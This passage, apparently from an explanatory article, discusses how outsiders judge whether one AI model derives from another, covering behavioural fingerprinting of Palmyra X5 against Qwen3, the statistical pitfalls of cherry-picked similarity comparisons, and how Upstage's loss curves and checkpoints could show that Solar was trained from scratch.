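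### Evidence from answers alone

When the weights aren't public, outsiders have even less evidence. *Forty Questions* (2026) describes a behavioural fingerprint that compares models' one-word answers. The company Writer markets Palmyra X5 as its own model without naming a base. On 96 questions, Palmyra X5 and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B were each other's closest match. Palmyra X5's next-closest match was further away by 2.3 nats per question. (A nat is a unit of information, and 2.3 nats correspond to a factor of ten in probability.) An earlier study that the paper cites found the two models about as close as two samples of answers from one model.

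This is much stronger than a vague resemblance in style, but the paper explicitly treats it as evidence that the models answer alike, not that one derives from the other. Writer bills 243 input tokens for a one-line question, so its service may add instructions that shape the answers. Training on Qwen's outputs could also make the answers similar without any inherited weights.

### How the disputes differ from the experiments

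Thakur and Khoury trained the models for their main tests themselves. Zeng and colleagues relied on developers' public statements about ancestry, but scored every pair the same way and published their misses for the weaker tests. In a public dispute, the accuser usually picks a suspicious pair first and then looks for similarities. Twelve models form 66 pairs, and each pair can be compared on many statistics, such as those of attention matrices, biases and normalization weights. With so many comparisons, some pair will always look unusually similar. A fair test would fix the statistic and the threshold beforehand, then count how often unrelated models exceed the threshold.

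The people involved also have interests. HonestAGI was anonymous, Ko runs an AI company, and Huawei and Upstage had reputations to protect. This is a reason to prefer evidence that outsiders can reproduce, though it doesn't make the evidence these parties offered wrong.

The accused developer has the best evidence, because only it knows how training began. ZDNet Korea's *뿔난 업스테이지, '솔라 오픈 100B' 中 모델 파생 의혹에 공개 검증 '맞불'* (2026) noted that Ko's analysis had not covered Solar's training data, logs or internal code, and that checkpoints and logs could show whether Upstage had fine-tuned an outside model. Upstage invited Ko and government officials to a public session on 2 January 2026. There it showed Solar's checkpoints, its loss curve (the prediction error over training) and the number of tokens processed, which it had recorded with the experiment-tracking service Weights & Biases.

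A loss curve can help show whether Solar was trained from scratch, because a model with random weights gives every token about the same probability. With Solar's vocabulary of 196,000 tokens, the starting loss should be near $\ln(196{,}000)$, or about 12.2. A working copy of GLM would start far lower, typically around 2. The loss would also start high if Upstage had kept only GLM's normalization weights and wiped the embeddings, attention matrices and experts, but copying would then have saved almost no compute.

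The records are strong evidence that Upstage trained the model from scratch, and together with the explanation for the cosine similarity they make a false alarm by far the most likely explanation. Dong-A Ilbo treats them as proof, but a developer could show a curve from a different run, and an audience in a room can't check that. The checkpoints allow a better test. An independent auditor could confirm that the earliest one is unrelated to GLM, that each later one descends from the one before, and that the last is the released model. The auditor could also repeat a short stretch of training, using about 1% of the original compute for 1% of the run, and see whether it ends near the next checkpoint.

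If Huawei trained Pangu Pro MoE from scratch, it should have had the same kind of records in July 2025, and it could show them to an auditor without publishing its training data.
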